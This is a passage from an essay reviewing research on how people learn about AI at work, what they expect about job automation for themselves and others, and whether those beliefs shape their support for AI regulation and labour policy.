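The best evidence that word of mouth matters at work concerns whether people try AI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. They compared engineers in the same division during the same week to see who started using Copilot CLI, a tool that carries out programming tasks for an engineer.

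An engineer was more likely to try the tool if colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks. The odds were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used it as when none had, and 82 percent higher when the engineer's own manager had used it. This may be partly because colleagues do similar work and so find the same tools useful, whether or not they talk about them.

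Colleagues' use was less strongly linked to whether engineers kept using the tool than to whether they tried it. Where more than a quarter of the wider group used it, engineers' odds of trying it were 216 percent higher, while their odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks were 66 percent higher. One explanation is that people see colleagues using a tool and decide it is worth trying, then rely on their own experience. These engineers had already had access to other AI coding tools for years, so the study is better evidence about how users influence each other than about how knowledge reaches people who avoid AI.

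People often hide their AI use at work, which limits what colleagues can learn from them. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used AI at least weekly, in fields such as law, data science and research. The interviewees learned from colleagues' tips, but they also saw removing the signs of AI from their work as proof of their expertise. The paper cites a survey in which 53 percent of employees didn't tell their employer they used AI.

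Hiding AI use could also make AI look worse than it is. Suppose a team writes 100 memos with AI, of which 90 are good and ten are bad. If colleagues recognise AI's part in nine of the good memos and eight of the bad ones, they will conclude that AI gets about half its memos right, rather than 90 percent. Nobody has measured how often colleagues spot AI in good and bad work, but an invented reference is much easier to recognise as AI's work than a clear paragraph is.

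People learn more when they use AI together. *Exploring the Role of Social Support when Integrating Generative AI* (2024) describes small-business owners who started using AI with the help of other owners, spouses and business partners. One learned ChatGPT from an entrepreneur she met at an event. Some shared an account and worked side by side, which let them watch how others wrote requests and find new uses. Someone sitting beside a user sees failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they don't have to judge AI by how confident the user sounds. The study was small and exploratory, though, and didn't test whether these owners judged AI's abilities better afterwards.

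The people around us also seem to affect how common we think AI use is. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at a liberal arts college estimated, on average, that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups of students who used it more also gave higher estimates. The researchers couldn't tell whether students judge from their friends or whether believing that everyone uses AI encourages them to use it. If students judge from their friends, someone whose friends avoid AI will underestimate how many people use it, and will also have fewer people to ask about it.

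AI may replace some of the conversations that would spread knowledge about it. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 computing students from seven North American universities. Students increasingly asked AI for help instead of their classmates, and some felt ashamed to use it in front of classmates. The researchers think this also affects students who don't use AI, because they have fewer chances to work with others. Those students would then also have fewer chances to hear from classmates which problems AI gets wrong.

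## What do people believe about the automation of their own and other people's jobs?

Most Americans expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, but far fewer expect it to take their own. Both expectations can be correct, because a technology can destroy many jobs and still spare most workers. But workers do seem to underestimate how much of their work machines could do. In a study in Germany, employees' estimates of that share were about half the experts' figure. Learning the experts' figure made employees more worried and slightly more interested in training, but they moved their estimates only about a quarter of the way towards it.

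### Three beliefs about automation

A person can hold separate beliefs about what machines could do, whether employers will use them, and how many jobs will be left afterwards. An accountant may think software could prepare all her clients' tax returns but doubt that her firm will buy it, because clients want a person to blame when something goes wrong. Or she may expect the firm to buy it and keep all its accountants. If the software halves the time a return takes, the firm needs half as many accountants to serve the same clients. If lower prices double the number of clients, it needs as many accountants as before, and if the number of clients triples, it needs 50 percent more.

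Economists call the loss of work to machines the displacement effect, and the extra demand for workers that comes from higher productivity the productivity effect. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reviews studies of industrial robots, most of which found no effect on total employment, although many people may have had to change jobs.

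Anthropic is an extreme case of AI doing much of the work while people stay busy. AI writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its software, yet its AI agents spend 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to reply, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the company's own figures.

Pollsters often ask only about job losses. But whether people expect job losses, like whether they worry about them, is poor evidence of what they think AI can do, since employers might also replace workers with cheap AI that does the work badly. Sacher and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the public and Anthropic's staff separately about AI's abilities, how widely companies will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. In the Public Record,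 Anthropic asked how well AI could do 14 tasks, but on job losses it measured only worry.

### How many jobs people expect to disappear

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years. It put the same question to 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 percent of the public and 39 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs. Fifty-six percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25 percent of the experts.

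The public and the experts agreed more closely about some occupations. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, though fewer than half of either group did. For truck drivers, 62 percent of experts but only 33 percent of the public expected fewer jobs.

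The experts' answers make sense if they expected new jobs to replace many of those that AI eliminates. Someone can expect truck driving jobs to decline without expecting total employment to fall. The public's answers suggest that people don't estimate the national total by adding up occupations. Many seem to start with a general expectation that AI will eliminate jobs, and become less sure when a pollster asks about a specific occupation. Between 13 and 26 percent said they weren't sure, depending on the occupation.

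Expectations have become gloomier since then. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites Quinnipiac University polls in which the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

In October 2026, the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched a monthly index of opinion about AI, based on answers from more than 7,300 adults. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a score of 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything below 50 is negative on balance. Positive answers led negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but trailed them by 30.4 points on whether it will create more jobs.

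That combination suggests that many people who expect job losses don't think AI is useless, since a useless technology wouldn't speed up growth. The evidence is weak, because the averages don't show whether the same people gave both answers. Also, people who reject the idea that AI will create more jobs may expect no change rather than fewer jobs. The overall score can't be used to judge beliefs about automation, because it includes attitudes such as support for new data centres.

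### How much of their own work people expect AI to do

On average, US workers expect that by 2030 AI will be able to do the work that fills 28 percent of their hours, while Anthropic's staff expect 75 percent, according to PyTorchKR's account of the survey by Sacher and colleagues. Five percent of US workers and more than half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work.

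These answers are about what AI will be able to do, not how employers will use it. The two groups also answered about different jobs, so the gap between their answers doesn't measure how much they disagree about AI. A hospital porter who says 10 percent and a programmer who says 80 percent could both be right. To measure the disagreement between the groups, researchers would have to ask both about the same list of jobs.

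The two groups gave very different figures for their own work, but in both, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment. CTB with Zhou Zhou describe the slope of this relationship as nearly identical in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues think the groups share a theory of the labour market and differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do.

This reading is reasonable, but the link is only a correlation. Someone who expects AI to have dramatic effects in general might give high answers to both questions without reasoning from one to the other. The correlation also doesn't show that the theory is right, because whether automation raises unemployment depends on how much demand grows and whether displaced workers find new jobs.

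### Do AI users fear for their jobs more or less?

In the Public Record, 64 percent of Americans were worried about AI causing job losses. The figure was 54 percent among people who used AI at work every day and 70 percent among people who didn't use it at all. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so these figures are not comparable with Pew's 56 percent, which includes only people who were extremely or very concerned.

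Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found the opposite pattern with a different question. They surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent. Workers who used AI on the job averaged 25 percent and other workers 18 percent, though non-users were asked only in the last round.

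Both results can be right because the surveys measured different things. Anthropic measured worry about a harm that AI might do, while Hartley and colleagues asked respondents how likely a specific event was in their own lives. A programmer who uses AI daily may think her job is at more risk than a plumber's, but worry less than the plumber does because she expects to find another job. The plumber may worry about what will happen to office workers. People who distrust AI tend to avoid it, which may also contribute to the difference.

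Among AI users, those who used AI more expected a higher risk of automation. Hartley and colleagues compared workers with similar backgrounds in the same broad type of occupation and found that an extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with an answer 3.2 points higher. The median user used AI for only five hours a week, so the amount of use accounts for little of the seven-point difference between users and non-users.

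People with above-median fear were more likely than others to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers become afraid when they watch AI do something central to their job. That is plausible, but the survey can't rule out that people in jobs at greater risk have more tasks that AI can do.

In a survey of Claude users, Anthropic (2026) reports that the people who had Claude do their work in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year, but were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They chose to use Claude, so they may be unusually optimistic.

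### "Other people's jobs, not mine"

Many surveys find that people expect automation to hurt workers in general more than themselves. The table compares four of them. The earliest dates from early 2019, before ChatGPT, when *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. The others are *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers by the economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos; a German survey cited by Lergetporer and colleagues; and a Pew Research Center survey of workers (2025).

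| Survey | Expectation for others | Expectation for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues, US and Germany, 2019 | Over 50% expect higher unemployment | Just over 25% fear losing their job within five years |
| German survey cited by Lergetporer and colleagues, 2022 | 54% see more losers than winners from structural change | 27% see themselves as losers |
| Pew, US | 64% of adults expect fewer jobs | 32% of workers expect fewer opportunities for themselves |
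| Groundwork Collaborative, US, 2026 | Two-thirds of workers expect AI to make work worse | 5% of high-paid and 10% of low-paid workers expect AI to replace their job |

The gap is about 25 to 32 points in the first three rows and about 60 in the last. The last gap is inflated because the general question combined job losses with greater pressure on workers, while the personal question was about AI replacing the respondent's job altogether. Someone who expects their job to get harder but not to disappear would add to the gap without being inconsistent. The two Pew figures also come from different samples.

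Even the smaller gaps don't prove that people are deceiving themselves. If automation eliminates the jobs of 10 percent of workers, everyone who expects job losses is right, and so are the 90 percent who expect to keep their own jobs. The German answers can also be consistent with each other. If 27 percent of people lose, fewer than 27 percent win, and the rest notice little difference, there are still more losers than winners.

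Jobs can also disappear without anyone being dismissed, when a company stops replacing people who leave. The people who lose out are those it would have hired. There are signs that AI is having this effect. An Anthropic study of the labour market found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, but some evidence that those occupations were hiring fewer young people. At Anthropic itself, the entry-level share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and about a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. An experienced engineer who expects fewer engineering jobs could therefore still be right to feel safe in their own.

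People's fears partly follow these differences. Anthropic found that early-career Claude users were more likely than senior ones to mention a threat to their jobs, and that users in the most exposed quarter of jobs did so three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for those in less exposed ones.

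The two kinds of expectation also seem to have different roots. Arntz and colleagues found that people's fears for their own jobs were strongly related to the kind of job they had, but their fears about national unemployment were not. Left-wing Americans were more worried about rising national unemployment than right-wing Americans in otherwise similar circumstances. People's expectations for themselves may therefore be better informed, since they know their own work much better than the national economy.

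Optimism about oneself probably still plays some part. Lergetporer and colleagues found that 66 percent of German workers thought employees in general would need more training in future, but only 50 percent thought people in their own occupation would. A better test would ask workers to estimate both their own chance of losing their job to AI and that of a typical worker in their occupation. In a representative sample the two averages should match, because the respondents are the typical workers, so if people rated themselves safer on average, some of them would have to be wrong.

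### What happens when workers learn how automatable their occupation is

The best evidence that workers underrate machines' ability to do their work comes from an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they surveyed 3,012 employed people in 1,118 occupations in Germany. Each person estimated what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation could be automated. The researchers compared these estimates with figures from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, whose experts had judged whether existing machines could do each task in full.

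The experts' estimates of the share of automatable tasks averaged 51 percent across the sample. About 68 percent of workers guessed too low, 21 percent guessed too high and 11 percent came within five points of the experts. Workers also had little idea how their occupation compared with others, since the correlation between their guesses and the experts' figures was only 0.2. In occupations where less than half of the tasks were automatable, the median guess was 20 percent and the median expert figure was 25 percent. In the other occupations, the median guess was 30 percent and the median expert figure was 75 percent, so the workers with the most reason to prepare were the furthest from the experts' figures.

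The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the figure for their occupation, in one sentence and a graphic, and told the others nothing. Everyone estimated how much of their job could be automated and answered questions about their plans for the next two years.

| Answer | Average without information (%) | Change, all workers (points) | Change, highly automatable occupations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
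| Share of own core tasks that machines could do | 26.8 | +5.1 | +12.9 |
| Chance of taking further training | 40.7 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Chance of retraining for another occupation | 27.1 | +3.4 | +5.2 |
| Share of pay they would give up while training | 9.6 | +1.3 | +2.6 |

Workers in less automatable occupations lowered their estimates by 2.4 points, so people were responding to the figure for their occupation and not just to the mention of automation. The information closed 28 percent of the gap between workers' estimates and the experts' figures. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because the figure describes a whole occupation and a worker's own job may involve unusual tasks. For example, a tax clerk who spends most of the day calming angry callers has good reason to think the experts' figure is too high for her.

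The information also made workers more concerned about their future, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and more likely to expect their work to change. Among workers in highly automatable occupations, it raised interest in training enough to nearly close the gap with other workers. Only people under 60 and those without a university entrance qualification responded to the information.

The workers only stated plans to retrain, and nobody checked whether they enrolled. Several findings give reason to doubt that many did. Only 39 percent of workers wanted more details about courses and funding when the survey offered them, and those who had learned how automatable their occupation was were no more likely to want them. The occupations these informed workers said they would retrain for were also no less automatable than those other workers chose. Nearly half said they couldn't afford training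 or lacked their employer's support, and a better estimate of automation doesn't remove either obstacle.

The workers' errors were measured against the experts' figures, which have problems of their own. The institute counted every core task equally, however long it takes. It rated administrative employees as 100 percent automatable with 2019 technology, yet Germany still employed many of them in 2022. If workers took "can be automated" to mean practical or affordable to automate, lower guesses were reasonable. But this can't explain the low correlation, because a stricter standard would lower everyone's guess and leave the occupations in roughly the same order. The experts' figures also predate modern language models, so they are now too low for many jobs that consist of reading and writing.

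### What happens when people learn that robots haven't cut total employment

Arntz and colleagues tried to correct exaggerated fears of overall job losses. They told one group of participants that digital technologies create work as well as replace it, and cited a study of several countries that found robots had no net effect on employment. They told a second group that robots had reduced the share of work going to low-skilled people, and gave a third group no information.

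The message about total employment reduced people's concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, about enough to move the median person to the 44th percentile of concern. The reduction came mainly from people who had been pessimistic about technology beforehand, and their concern had not risen again by the time of a follow-up survey. The message about low-skilled workers had little effect, probably because around 90 percent of people already expected automation to hurt some groups more than others.

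Neither message clearly changed people's plans for their own work, such as training or changing occupation. This makes sense because hearing that total employment will hold up doesn't help a worker know whether her own skills will still be in demand. The German workers in the other experiment, who were given a figure for their own occupation, did change their plans.

It is less certain that the message made people more accurate. The evidence was about robots, but the survey's definition of digital technology also covered artificial intelligence and big data. Economists also disagree about the effects of robots. Lergetporer and colleagues cite a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas that used them most. They also cite a German labour ministry forecast that 5.3 million jobs would disappear by 2040 and only 3.6 million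 new ones would appear. Germans who expected fewer jobs therefore agreed with the ministry, although fewer jobs needn't mean more unemployment in a country whose workforce is ageing.

### What we can check these beliefs against

Beliefs about what machines can do now are the easiest to check, using expert ratings like the German ones or direct tests of AI on the tasks. Beliefs about whether employers use AI can be checked against workplace surveys. Anthropic found that people used AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could feasibly do, so someone who overestimates how much employers use AI today may still be right about its abilities.

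Employment data so far provide little support for the largest fears about AI already destroying jobs. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, and their results rule out mass displacement. They conclude that workers' fears have not been borne out, but workers were estimating their risk over the next two years. The first of them answered in March 2025, so none of those two-year periods had ended when the paper came out in July 2026.

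The 20 percent average is still suspiciously high. Hartley and colleagues cite estimates that American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at between 13 and 18 percent a year, or between 24 and 33 percent over two years. AI would have to account for most of that risk. Naming a cause in a question may make people think it more likely. Estimates also varied widely. Among workers who didn't use AI on the job, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent, so the rest must have averaged at least about 33 percent to bring the group's mean to 18 percent.

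Reports of actual losses are much lower. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6 percent said they had got a job that AI created. The 3 percent is probably too low, because the poll left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another. In an August survey that Berkowitz mentions, more than a quarter of young adults said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. The two figures are closer than they look, because if 3 percent of people have lost a job to AI, a group of ten people has a 26 percent chance of including at least one.

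Expectations about the next 20 years can't yet be checked in the same way. Pew's question, for instance, has to wait until 2044. The 25-point gap between the public and the experts may not be the public's error, because the experts were AI researchers, who know more about software than about labour markets. AI experts have also underestimated recent progress, according to Todd's comparison of forecasts. That progress could raise or lower the number of jobs, so their underestimate doesn't show which group will be closer.

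Professional forecasts of job losses have a poor record and often disagree. Anthropic describes how a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. Lergetporer and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of American jobs with more than a 70 percent risk of automation, 47 percent and 9 percent. They differ mainly because the first team rated whole occupations and the second looked at the tasks within each job. A quarter of workers feared for their own jobs in 2019, so workers as a group were too optimistic by the first estimate and too pessimistic by the second.

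Newer forecasts are no closer together. Nolan reports that Anthropic has published three very different scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI's effect is roughly comparable to the internet's and another in which AI can do half of all knowledge work. TechEquity read 28 of the studies that news articles cite most often and found that 13 predicted or reported significant job losses. Whether or not a member of the public expects large losses, many professionals share their view.

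Forecasts over a single year would be much easier to check. In 2024, American workers estimated, on average, a 13 percent chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, close to the 16 percent who lose one in a typical year. Researchers could ask the same people how likely they are to lose their job to AI within 12 months, then contact them again a year later. They would need to score each person's answer as well as the average, since individual errors can cancel out in the average.

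## Do these beliefs change what people want from policy?

Researchers have often changed what people believe about automation without changing which policies they support. When policy preferences did change in these experiments, people usually became more supportive of regulating or slowing the technology, and less often of compensating workers. Most Americans, including those who use AI most, already want the government to regulate it, so people don't seem to need an accurate idea of what AI can do to support regulating it.

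### What Americans ask for

In the Public Record, 71 percent of Americans told Anthropic that the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. The figure was 74 percent among the 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. These heavy users trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, and they were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. But on eight subjects, such as privacy and child safety, they wanted almost the same amount of government involvement as everyone else.

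"Involved" could mean anything from funding research to banning a product. In summer 2026, Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fifty-nine percent chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal regulation. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

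The table compares three 2026 polls that asked whether AI is developing too fast: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on interviews with 2,140 adults online and by telephone. The last column leaves out people who chose none of the three answers.

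| Poll | Dates (2026) | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Too fast, among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 75 |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65 | 22 | 1 | 74 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64 | 27 | 8 | 65 |

The share answering "too fast" hardly changed over seven months in which the best models went from failing most of the hardest maths tests to passing nearly all of them. The figure in the last column fell, but that may be because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers.

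None of these questions asked what AI can do, and people can answer "too fast" because they think AI works badly or because they think it is becoming too powerful. In a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI's development rather than stop it.

People can also think AI is developing too fast without making a slowdown a priority. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 27 percent chose slowing its development for safety, while 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety ahead of growth.

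### Telling people about automation

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to find out whether learning about automation changes people's politics. Making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). People also kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a far greater threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). However, Zhang's participants did change their factual beliefs about the risk of automation, as Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia note in a review of this research in *Rage Against the Machine* (2024).

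UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) describes a later experiment by Zhang and Anil Menon. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages, which said that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the messages made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. A nearer date generally changed neither concern nor policy preferences.

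The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each group had about 610 people. At that size, a yes-or-no question could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 percentage points between two of the date groups, or 6.5 points between the control group and the other three combined. Messages about AI often have smaller effects than that.

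A much larger experiment did change preferences. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement. In the optimistic version, the politician said that automation and AI would create jobs and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic version, the politician said that they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

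| Change, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

These changes are in the expected direction, but each statement combined a prediction with a promise. Someone may have liked the promise to protect workers without becoming more convinced that AI would take their jobs. The effect on particular policies was also less clear, because all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

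Battiston and colleagues also found that people's support for a policy was a poor guide to whether they would act on it. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign one of three petitions on AI, but only about 3 percent then did so on the petition website. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement reduced the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points.

Their paper also describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to testing beliefs about AI's abilities. Workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos raised support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution.

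In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) similarly found that workers in Spain who were concerned about technology wanted to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for those who lose out. Most workers weren't worried, and few wanted to slow technology down.

There is at least one exception. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a researchers' column republished by Naked Capitalism, reports that fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. These workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation, whereas the German workers who learned how automatable their occupation was became more interested in training.

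### Letting people use ChatGPT

Haslberger and colleagues thought that information alone might be too weak to change people's minds, so they had people use AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT for three tasks: improving an angry email, judging two opposing essays and answering questions about a difficult text. The rest did the same tasks without it. They then asked both groups about their jobs, AI and the government's responsibilities.

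| Answer | Without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |
| AI or other software is likely to replace my job within five years | 19% | −3 points (not significant) |
| The government should ensure training for all who want it (1–5) | 4.13 | +0.21 |
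| The government should ensure a job for all who want one (1–5) | 3.82 | +0.14 (borderline) |
| The government should ensure a reasonable living standard for the unemployed (1–5) | 4.03 | +0.13 (borderline) |

Using ChatGPT for half an hour made people less supportive of limiting AI but somewhat more supportive of government training. The effect on support for training was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention. People who had used ChatGPT also placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an 11-point political scale.

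The participants felt no more at risk themselves, so personal risk, which economists often expect to make people want a stronger safety net, can't explain these results. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who had used ChatGPT expected to gain from it but worried about others who wouldn't. This is plausible, but they proposed it after registering their predictions and didn't test it directly. We also can't tell whether a higher opinion of ChatGPT's abilities caused the changes. The great majority of those who used it rated it as useful, but the researchers left a proper test of the causes to later work.

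Men and women also reacted in opposite ways. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points and lowered women's by about as much. The overall effect was positive because two-thirds of the participants were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been close to zero.

*Does AI change what people expect from government* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) reports the researchers' warning that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and more companies adopt it. The models people used in July 2023 were far weaker than today's.

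### Why a belief can change alone

A fact about what AI can do supports a policy only when it is combined with a view about what the policy would achieve and who should bear its burdens. For example, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the AP-NORC poll, reports that heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump opposes one because China might gain an advantage. Both positions assume that AI is very powerful, so someone who came to believe this could support either one.

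Arntz and colleagues found something similar among ordinary people. Giving people information about automation reduced their concerns, but it changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had previously believed about the future of work. These effects can cancel out in the average.

The effect of a message also shrinks at each step. If a message raises people's estimates of AI's ability by 5 points, and each 10-point rise in the estimate increases support for some rule by 3 points, the message will raise support by only 1.5 points. An experiment would need about 17,000 people per group to detect that reliably, and even Battiston and colleagues had only about 3,000 in their control group. Most existing experiments would therefore miss such an effect, even though a large correction of public beliefs would still noticeably change support.

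Some policies are already so popular that support has little room to grow. In the British experiment, people who hadn't used ChatGPT rated government training 4.1 out of 5 on average.

People may also agree that a problem is serious but doubt that the government can solve it. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A worker who learns that software can do most of her job may not want a retraining program if she expects the government to run it badly.

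### Will rules come too late?

People who think AI is advancing quickly often worry that the public underestimates it and won't support rules until it has caused harm. The public has expected too little of AI, and its expectations barely changed over a period of rapid progress. When Anelli and colleagues showed workers AI doing the workers' own tasks, support for restrictions rose, so support may be lower than it would be if people knew what AI can do.

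In *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek warns that mass job losses would lead to missed loan payments, defaults and falling consumer demand, which could turn a shock into a crisis. He wants economists to plan for several scenarios now so that policymakers are prepared. Once such a downturn had begun, a government would have little time to win public support for new measures.

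Americans underestimate AI, yet a majority wants strict regulation and about two-thirds think the government has done too little. Understanding AI's abilities better might even reduce support for limits, as using ChatGPT did in Britain. Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones, and that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing which.

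It is more plausible that these beliefs change how strongly people feel about policy than which side they take. Support for regulation seems broad but shallow, since few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash against AI hasn't started yet. If people expected AI to be able to do their jobs within five years, they might vote on the issue instead of just agreeing with a pollster. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

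### Do inflated beliefs help companies?

Critics of the AI industry have the opposite worry, that exaggerated beliefs about AI help companies win customers, investors and favourable treatment, and draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Gebru and Bender make a version of this case, and Green argues that hype concentrates power in the industry even when it is accurate.

The best experimental support comes from Battiston and colleagues' study, in which an optimistic statement made people less likely to want politicians to intervene and 8.3 points more likely to give pro-market arguments about AI. It also raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points. People who hear about AI mainly from those who sell it might respond the same way.

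But the pessimistic statement, which also presented AI as powerful, had a larger effect in the other direction, so exaggerating how many jobs AI will destroy would be a poor way for companies to avoid regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the Public Record, Americans most wanted government action on privacy (56 percent), child safety (52 percent) and liability for harm (49 percent), all of which concern existing problems.

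Korinek doubts that people at the AI companies are trying to create hype, and usually has the sense that they are "just as terrified as I am". He is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, so he knows these people better than most critics do but is less independent. His impression is also only about their sincerity, and people can sincerely hold a belief that is false and profitable.

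More careful critics accept that AI is very capable but dispute how fast it will change the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the view that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity and the internet. Supporters of this view expect AI to have an enormous effect, but over decades. If they are right, someone could judge AI's abilities correctly and still support the wrong policies, such as emergency measures against sudden mass unemployment that never arrives. November's proofs can't settle how fast the economy will change, because that depends on thousands of firms reorganising their work, which proving a theorem doesn't require.

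### Do trust and values matter more?

A third group thinks that policy preferences depend mainly on whom people trust and what they value, so correcting people's beliefs about AI would do little to change those preferences. The most direct evidence for this view comes from the experiments by Zhang and by Menon and Zhang, which changed people's beliefs or fears but not their policy preferences.

Low trust in companies could explain the demand for oversight, since people who distrust a company have a reason to want it regulated however capable its AI is. In the Public Record, 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43 percent who trusted independent experts. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

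Party loyalty may matter too. In the YouGov poll in late May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought so. Republicans may have been following Trump, though some of the change could also come from comparing two pollsters that asked different questions.

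The Rutgers surveys suggest that trust in AI isn't a reliable guide to policy preferences. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Although Republicans had become the more confident party, 57 percent of them wanted AI strictly regulated, compared with 62 percent of Democrats. The two parties may want strict regulation for different reasons, or may mean different things by it.

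The null results also don't rule out that beliefs matter, since most of the experiments were too small to detect modest effects and the largest one found some. Trust depends partly on beliefs about ability. For example, a patient who learns that an AI system misses one cancer in five has a new reason not to trust it.

### Do officials' beliefs matter more than the public's?

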